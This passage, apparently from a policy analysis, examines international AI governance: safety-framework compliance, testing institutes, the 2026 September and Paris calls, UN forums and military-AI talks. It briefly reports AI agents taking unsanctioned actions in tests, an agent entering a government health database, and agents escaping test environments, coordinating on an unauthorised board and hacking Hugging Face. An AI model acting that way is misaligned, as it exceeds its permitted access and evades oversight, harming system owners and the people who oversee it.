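Studies of the Seoul commitments are less favourable. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of the pledge by the Paris deadline. According to CSIS, the group later gave Anthropic a B− on its tracker and the other leading developers a C or worse. The grades reflect the judgement of a group that campaigns for stricter rules, so they are most useful for comparing companies.

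In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored how much the 12 published frameworks commit companies to do. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which is a demanding standard for a practice that was two years old. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Much of the shortfall isn't due to the field being new, because a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

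Many of the scores are low because of the wording, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Companies often write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and it is unclear who could order the pause. Several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so one company's lower standards could justify another's.

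According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. At that point Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as highly capable in cybersecurity, shows why such reviews would help. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that, under OpenAI's own framework, this classification should have triggered extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and presents the release as a case of evading the rules. Before 2026 only the company's reputation would have been at stake, but under SB 53 failing to comply with one's own framework can also violate state law.

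Research on compliance with G7 commitments mostly covers governments. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gives each member +1 for fully keeping a summit promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing to keep it. A government could score well on AI by promoting the Hiroshima code, even if no developer changed anything because of it.

### Compliance and effect

A company can keep a promise without changing its behaviour. In the White House study, the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92 percent. But half of the companies met it automatically because they made no models that generate sound or images. All 16 companies also reported their models' capabilities, which they had good commercial reasons to do anyway.

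Selection may also explain some of the scores. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, their high scores are weak evidence of what the White House achieved. The study has no measurements from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so it can't separate the effect of signing from what companies would have done anyway.

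The Seoul commitments provide somewhat better evidence of an effect, because nine companies published frameworks only after promising to. The Paris deadline probably sped up some of these, but other pressures were growing at the same time, including the EU's new law and guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Eight signatories missed the deadline without any obvious penalty, so the promise alone was not enough to make every company publish on time.

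Publishing a framework is also only a first step towards safer conduct. The median score was 18 percent, so most frameworks leave companies free to do nearly anything they would have done without one. The clearest sign that a framework had an effect would be a company delaying or restricting a model because of it, to its own disadvantage, when competitors without a framework did not.

Companies can also stay in compliance by rewriting their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 onwards, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision could mean that a company is learning, or that it weakens commitments when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute evidently suspects the latter in at least one case, since it has urged Anthropic to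 reverse a change in version 3.0.

SB 53 should make changes to developers' safety frameworks easier to judge, because companies now have to publish their reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink treat justifications as the best evidence that a norm exists. The United States refused to join the landmine ban but carefully explained why it still needed mines in Korea. It would probably not have done so if nobody had expected it to give them up. If developers argue carefully that a weaker framework is just as safe, the norm has some influence on them. If they stop explaining, or give the same empty reason each time, it probably doesn't.

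By this test, the norm of publishing a safety framework has spread widely among American developers but isn't yet a habit. Companies still disagree about what a framework should contain, and China, one of the two critical states, is largely outside the norm because Chinese frameworks are missing.

### Authority based on expertise

Governments without a frontier developer can also influence norms by knowing more than others about what models can do. Finnemore and Sikkink cite a study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. AI security institutes, which test advanced models for governments, could have similar influence. Their scientists can help decide what counts as an adequate test, and companies and legislators may then adopt that standard.

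Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the best-known example. Developers give it access to models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. In late 2024, for instance, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents that took unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. It recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

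The institute can warn a developer, brief ministers and publish what it finds. It can't demand a model that a company doesn't want to share, delay a release or impose a fine. This is typical of such bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings.

Companies may cooperate partly because the scientists who see their unreleased models can't block them, which makes sharing a model less risky. But the arrangement works best with companies that already want to be tested, and the least careful developers have the most reason to refuse.

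The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on agreements. According to CSIS, it has them with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its position is still much stronger than the British institute's, because the US government can use export controls against a model, as it did in June 2026.

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine states and the EU founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes have. Its members run joint tests to check whether different teams get the same result from the same model. This matters for norms because a company can dismiss one institute's finding as a quirk of its method much more easily than a result that several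 have reproduced. The network can't require its members to use a common test or companies to pass one.

Singapore has used testing to gain a place in these discussions that its size wouldn't give it. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit companies can use to test their own systems. It later led a joint exercise in which members of the network tested models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili. Developers do much of their safety work in English, so safeguards may be weaker in other languages. A small multilingual state is well placed to look for these weaknesses. American and Chinese companies can both accept tests from an intermediary like Singapore, though they are also free to ignore the results.

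The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, does for published research what the institutes do for testing. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two full editions have followed. Experts nominated by about 30 governments advise on it. The report summarises the evidence without recommending policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to accept. But its writers depend mostly on what companies and researchers choose to publish, and have no right to inspect a model.

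Access that depends on agreements can also end suddenly. Taken literally, the American order of June 2026 covered British government scientists too, regardless of what Anthropic had agreed with them.

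## Coalitions: small groups and universal forums

A government can do little alone if its testing institute finds that a foreign model is dangerous. Several governments can do more, provided they agree on what to ask for and stay united when a developer or a great power objects.

A coalition can coordinate its members' positions on one issue without a treaty, office or budget. Members of an alliance such as NATO commit to more because they promise to defend one another in unforeseen wars. An organisation such as the OECD has staff, a fixed membership and a decision-making procedure, so it can keep working when its founders lose interest. Joining a coalition commits governments to little, so they can form one within weeks and leave it just as quickly.

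States that sign the same statement become a coalition only if they go on to act together, for example by voting as a bloc at the United Nations or accepting one another's test results. The groups that mid-sized states assembled in the autumn of 2026 have produced texts but little joint action.

### Few members or all of them

A coalition's founder has to decide how many states to invite. A small group can usually agree on more, because it has fewer objections to resolve and can leave out the governments most likely to object. This is the trade-off between participation and depth again, but a small group also has less standing to expect other states to follow what it agrees.

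Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued for universal forums at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, demanding "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Her implied complaint about exclusion has some basis. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, only seven countries, all developed, took part in every major AI governance initiative that a 2024 UN report examined. Governments also have less reason to spend money enforcing rules they had no say in.

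How much wide membership matters depends on the rule. A limit on how companies train frontier models needs the consent of the few countries where those companies train them, and Barbados could add little except its approval. A system for reporting AI accidents needs more members because accidents can happen anywhere. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had got into a government database of health statistics. A reporting system limited to countries with developers would have missed that incident.

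### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this incident as part of the background to that week's diplomacy. Stubb said governments could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and argued for cooperation, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

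The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
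3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the text, but it is unclear who would impose the requirement. The first demand is addressed to companies, which can't make testing mandatory for their competitors, and no signatory promises to pass a law that would. "Explore" is also a weak verb for so large an idea. The call is still far more direct than the New Delhi declaration of seven months earlier.

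Twenty-two leaders signed the call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open to other leaders, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count may include Finland twice.

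Stanciuc also lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as notable absences. The United States and China matter most for the demand on companies. The other four have each hosted an AI summit or launched a process of their own, and three had further plans. France convened the UN Security Council on AI two days after the launch. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, promoted the Hiroshima process in her speech to the Assembly and said Japan would host a summit "at the earliest opportunity". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

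These governments may have objected to the content, but it seems at least as likely that they preferred to sign a text they had written themselves. France, Japan and Britain signed a similar one seven weeks later. India's case is harder to explain by rivalry alone. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with an international body that sets standards.

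### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies could sign alongside governments.

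The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six states and a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. According to both, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Five of the nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the September call.

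The signatories made pledges on testing, responsibility and warnings. On testing, they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

On responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". Governments recognised a need for clear law on who is accountable for large-scale damage. They promised confidential channels through which employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation.

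The pledges on warnings are the vaguest. The signatories are "committed to" sharing information about serious incidents, but they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" them do so.

The shutdown pledge is probably the most useful, since it covers what happens inside a company before release, where mid-sized states have the least authority. But it applies only to operations the developer controls, so it can't cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model. For those, developers merely "acknowledge" the danger of users removing the safeguards.

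The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with their existing practices. A company that lets outsiders see very little today could keep this promise without changing anything.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc's report adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. The text contains no deadline or penalty, and no common body decides whether a company has kept its promises. Even the Seoul commitments of 2024 included a deadline and a provision for companies to set risk thresholds.

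In one much tougher-sounding clause, the signatories commit to "strict compliance", under the oversight of competent national authorities, with rigorous safety standards that those authorities have set or recognised. This commitment is only as strong as the national standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, where the federal government has no mandatory safety standard for frontier models. The pledge might still gain some legal force through California's SB 53, which would oblige a large developer to follow its Paris promises if it wrote them into its own safety framework.

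### The two texts compared

| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch government's list |
| Who is supposed to act | Companies, governments and UN members, most of which did not sign | The signatories |
| What they should do | Test models before release, share incident reports, explore an international institution | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, publish test results, protect whistleblowers |
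| Legal force | None | None |
| Who checks | Nobody for now; the proposed institution would "enable verification" | National authorities and independent evaluators, with no common body |

Neither text is legally binding. The September call contains larger demands, but they are directed at companies that had no part in it. The companies in Paris promised less, but their promises concern their own conduct, and journalists or legislators can quote those promises back to them.

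The smaller group of states produced the more detailed text, which fits the idea that small groups can agree on more. This is weak evidence, though, because the companies were also present in Paris and could say what they were prepared to do. It is also unclear how far the details depart from existing practice. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably shut down their own models before 9 November, so the pledge may not have required them to change anything. A better sign of depth would be a company having to build something new or publish an embarrassing test result.

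Pairs of governments can be more specific still. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), under which Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing models and knowledge of their risks. The statement also covers computing infrastructure and military AI, but it creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law. The two governments seem to have wanted practical cooperation between agencies, which doesn't need a treaty. The difficulty of getting many states to agree can't explain the choice, since only two friendly governments were involved.

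### The United Nations route

The UN's own process began in September 2024, when an advisory body published a report recommending a scientific panel on AI, similar to those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's findings. Member states accepted both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation over the details, and the General Assembly approved the result by consensus in August 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

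Governments disagreed about who should control the panel. Many developing countries emphasised national sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel, while many Western countries wanted independent experts chosen on merit. The governments excluded military AI from the process. CSIS describes the outcome as a "minimum common denominator", which consensus among 193 states tends to produce.

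The United States rejected the UN process. At the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios dismissed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported the process and warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. That argument appeals to developing countries and also suits China, because rules written by consensus at the UN would dilute American influence.

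The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings calls it the first international AI forum to seat every UN member alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Like Spain and Costa Rica before them, El Salvador and Estonia gained a role in AI diplomacy that their technology and markets could not have earned them.

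In Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, because a finance ministry in a country with few data centres can't inspect a laboratory in California but can ask for money to train engineers. A forum in which every state has an equal voice will therefore probably spend much of its time on issues other than frontier risks.

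Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, contends in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that governments and companies don't agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. The rankings from Geneva fit the second account better, since even a good roadmap will achieve little if most governments want to work on other issues first.

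Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports a more modest use of the forum, a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions advance their own projects inside the UN process. Costa Rica suggested a target of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This means shared terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in many languages. A developer in Nairobi could then test a product once and use the results in several countries, and regulators in Singapore could understand an incident report from Brazil.

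Chatham House accepts that this would do nothing to restrain the United States or China. But the work is technical and doesn't need their permission, and it might help the other countries act together later. A new secretary-general can't abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it little money or attention.

The scientific panel has moved faster than the diplomats. It had a preliminary report ready for Geneva, and by the opening of the General Assembly in September it had published an account of July's break-in at Hugging Face. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under new co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the co-chairs use the panel's work to structure the meeting. This could make safety a higher priority again, since the panel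 can show evidence of an incident to governments that came to discuss training and computing power.

France instead used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a ministerial meeting on 23 September, the Council's first to focus specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly can't, but the United States and China can each veto them. Kratsios told the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Around the same time, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Coalitions of mid-sized states may have helped create the demand for such a deal, but they weren't parties to it.

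### What governments outside the West asked for

At the 2026 General Assembly, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Jahangir and Hendrix collected the views of eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Among them, only Türkiye called for a treaty. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. His foreign minister had signed the much less ambitious September call.

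Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took seriously the proposals to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a slowdown could let a few countries or companies control access to the technology. A rule that stops newcomers but lets the leaders keep what they have would do that. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan never joined, has this structure, since five members may keep their nuclear weapons and the others may not acquire any. The American order of June 2026 had also just shown how suddenly one government can cut off everyone else's access.

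Dar objects to a certain kind of slowdown, and some guarantee of access would answer that objection. The September call partly does so with its request for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This wording may have helped win over Kenya and South Africa, but it does not specify who would provide the access or pay for it.

Other governments rejected the emphasis on risk. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, speaking on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI preemptively and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that use AI agents. Milei and Erdoğan are unlikely to accept the same wording on mandatory testing.

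Much of the rest was about sharing the benefits. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss AI's basic benefits. South Africa and Congo linked their claims to their minerals, which include Congo's cobalt. They were seeking leverage, but selling a raw material gives a government less influence over AI than making the machines that print chips.

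Most of these countries want a say in the rules and a share of the technology, but they differ on whether frontier models need restraining at all, so they don't form a single bloc for or against more regulation. A European government that recruits them for a safety coalition will probably have to offer something in return, such as computing time or trained evaluators, though so far such offers have mostly not been fulfilled.

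### Canada, Britain and a middle-power bloc

Canada and Britain have each proposed to organise the mid-sized states more firmly. Mark Carney's plan, the more demanding of the two, would pool Canada's computing power and supply-chain leverage with those of Britain, other European countries, Japan and South Korea. The group would be small and would leave out both great powers. Meanwhile, Canada has signed both the September call and the Paris Call.

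Burnham's plan for the G20 is broader. He told the General Assembly that Britain would make AI central to its presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But it would need American consent, so it would probably be about as mild as the New Delhi declaration.

Chatham House thinks Britain is well placed to rally the middle powers, at least on making their rules compatible. Britain has strong safety research, talks to both Washington and Beijing, and reaches many developing countries through the Commonwealth. Chatham House also counts British membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, as an advantage. Membership does give Britain a hearing in Washington, but it also makes Britain an awkward leader for Carney's bloc, which is meant to bargain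 with the United States. Leading that bloc could put Britain's valued place in Pax Silica at risk.

The two plans could also compete for officials' time. Ministers and officials who spend 2027 negotiating a G20 text have less time for a smaller group, and Switzerland and Japan also want their attention for summits. Each new host has a reason to start a new text named after its own city. However, the Paris Call cites the September call and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, so hosts don't start from nothing every time.

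### Why coalitions are hard to hold together

Like the treaties that Barrett studied, a coalition lasts only while each member gains from staying. Judging by their statements that week, the members of the September call seem to have signed for different reasons. A great power can exploit this by offering one of them something better, such as chips, investment or early access to a new model. These are valuable to a single government, and the other members have no way to punish it for accepting.

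Several signatories already belonged to a group led by a great power. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU were in Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan had also signed up to China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. All three countries and the president of the European Commission signed the September call despite reports that the State Department had drafted a letter opposing conflicting initiatives.

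A government can belong to an American-led group and still ask for mandatory testing and an international institution, which is mildly encouraging for Norway and Finland. However, signing required no law, money or vote, and these governments haven't yet had to choose between the group and those requests.

The Paris Call offers a second, rougher test of the theory that American partners join when a text avoids what the United States opposes. Britain and Japan, both members of Pax Silica, stayed out in September but signed in Paris. The Paris text drops the idea of a new international institution, the part Washington would dislike most, so their signatures fit the theory. Germany fits it badly, because it signed the bolder September text but isn't on the Paris list. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the September call are missing from that list, including Denmark, Kenya and Singapore, though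 some may not have been invited.

A General Assembly vote to create the institution that the September call asks states to explore would test how far the signatories will act together. Kazakhstan would have to weigh its place in Pax Silica, and the Netherlands would have to consider American controls on the machines that ASML exports. The signatories would become a full coalition if both countries voted in favour despite American objections, but if they abstained, Norway and Finland would be left with the support of the countries with the least to lose.

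## Military AI: voluntary principles and the campaign for a treaty

Mid-sized states are pursuing voluntary principles and binding law on military AI at the same time. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits where states draw up voluntary principles for armed forces, and the Netherlands also chaired the UN talks on a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. Both efforts depend on the same great powers, so the two approaches can be compared more fairly here than on most subjects.

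The summits deal with all military uses of AI, including software that plans supplies, sorts through drone footage or suggests targets to an officer. The treaty campaign is only about autonomous weapons. UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

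### The REAIM summits

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in February 2023. Its Call to Action states that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations", a line Natorski quotes as typical of how governments present AI as the start of a new era. The document called for human oversight and invited governments to write national strategies. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the non-binding text. The United States also used the summit to launch its own voluntary declaration.

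The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific Blueprint for Action. It called for risk assessments and for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and said AI must not help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Sixty-one of the more than 90 states present endorsed it, including the United States but not China.

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The summit's text, Pathways to Action, sets out principles such as compliance with the law, sustained human involvement and help for countries with less expertise. According to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), only 35 of the 85 states attending signed it, and neither the United States nor China did.

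Ariga offers two explanations for the drop. Governments are wary of accepting limits that their rivals reject. Some are also unsure where their relations with Washington or Beijing are heading, and don't want to endorse principles that may later be awkward. American policy had changed. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and says it wants frontier models in operational use within 30 days of their public release. Allies that had signed alongside the United States in Seoul would have had to sign without it in A Coruña. The change in American policy can't explain China's choice, since China had already dropped out while the United States was still signing.

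The United States did not sign the A Coruña text on military AI, but two weeks later it signed the New Delhi declaration on civilian AI. Both were voluntary, so the lack of legal force alone does not explain the American signature in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration commits signatories to almost nothing, while the A Coruña text includes the kind of checks by armies that the American strategy treats as delay.

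It is hard to name a weapon or programme that any army changed because of REAIM, although military secrecy would hide most such changes. The clearest result is at the UN, where the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024 and a follow-up resolution the next year set up informal exchanges in Geneva. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

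Ariga wants mid-sized states to strengthen the principles through Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Members could require anyone seeking access to shared computing power or joint projects to meet common standards for testing, audits and incident reports. A supplier would then lose business by ignoring the standards. The weakness of the plan is that the United States wants to deploy military AI faster, and its allies depend on it for software. Ariga compares them to countries that bought American F-35 jets and now rely on American updates to fly them. Such allies could end up using AI systems that never went through the reviews they support in public.

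Ariga's own account of Anthropic shows how little control a supplier may have. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance, and the US government banned its products. But Claude was so embedded in the American military's systems that it remained in use during the strikes on Iran. If the developer couldn't enforce its conditions, a Dutch or Korean ministry would probably find it even harder to enforce conditions on a component.

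### A veto in Geneva and a majority in New York

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" after each round. In September 2025 Brazil said, on behalf of 42 countries, that this text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

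On 5 September 2026, all 128 parties accepted a text that defines autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Agreeing on a definition after twelve years was progress, but campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the result "heavily watered-down". Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty.

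No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Members vote on each resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and again in the full Assembly. The table shows the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
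| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal talks in New York, open to every state |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That the CCW parties finish their draft |

The two votes in a year differ partly because some delegations miss one of them. In 2024, for example, Botswana, Grenada and three others added their votes at the second stage, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The committee approved a fourth resolution in autumn 2026 with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), so support has hardly changed in three years.

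The positions of the most important states have moved more. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the third. China abstained on both. It has said for years that it would accept a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can switch off once launched, which few armies would want anyway. India opposed the first resolution (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023), but in 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained. Türkiye, a leading exporter of armed drones, abstained in 2025.

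These majorities are less impressive given what they voted for. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) notes the Secretary-General's appeals for a binding treaty but doesn't call for one itself. It asks the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 164 states that outvoted Russia in New York therefore sent the question back to the CCW in Geneva, where Russia could block them.

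A stronger text might well have won fewer votes. On the same day, the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. That resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France and Britain voted against it. The two votes aren't a clean comparison, because states also disagree about nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to AI, but the lower support is consistent with the general trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them.

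### The November review conference

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to review the convention and decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the EU's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), said the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and held all the week's talks informally.

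A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort as a bloc. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war were enough.

Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that someone objects to. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both, and they were removed by half past three.

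The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether it is binding, and each will still have a veto. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported the outcome as a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which overstates the agreement because the text leaves their legal status open.

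Thöni has a point, since the earlier mandate covered only "elements" and the new one covers an instrument. But the majority made nearly all the concessions. It gave up the binding form, then the verb, then the content, and in return got two more years in the same forum.

The size of that majority depends on what states are asked to support. In 2025, 164 states voted for the Assembly's resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters at the review conference, including some states that were only open to negotiating. About a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Treaty talks outside the CCW could probably start with about 98 states, but would probably have fewer once the text contained actual prohibitions.

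### The landmine ban

Campaigners have a precedent for leaving the CCW in the effort to ban landmines. In May 1996 a CCW review conference tightened limits on the use of landmines but did not ban them, because the parties had to agree by consensus. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a full ban before the end of 1997.

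Austria drafted the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Belgium hosted a meeting where governments declared their support for a ban, a condition for taking part fully in the final talks. This requirement kept out states that might have joined only to weaken the text. Norway hosted the talks in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt the treaty. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay for some of its obligations. The other governments refused, and it withdrew its proposals. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, 19 months after talks in Geneva had failed.

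The Ottawa Treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, though many have needed extensions. It came into force in 1999 and has about 160 members, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined.

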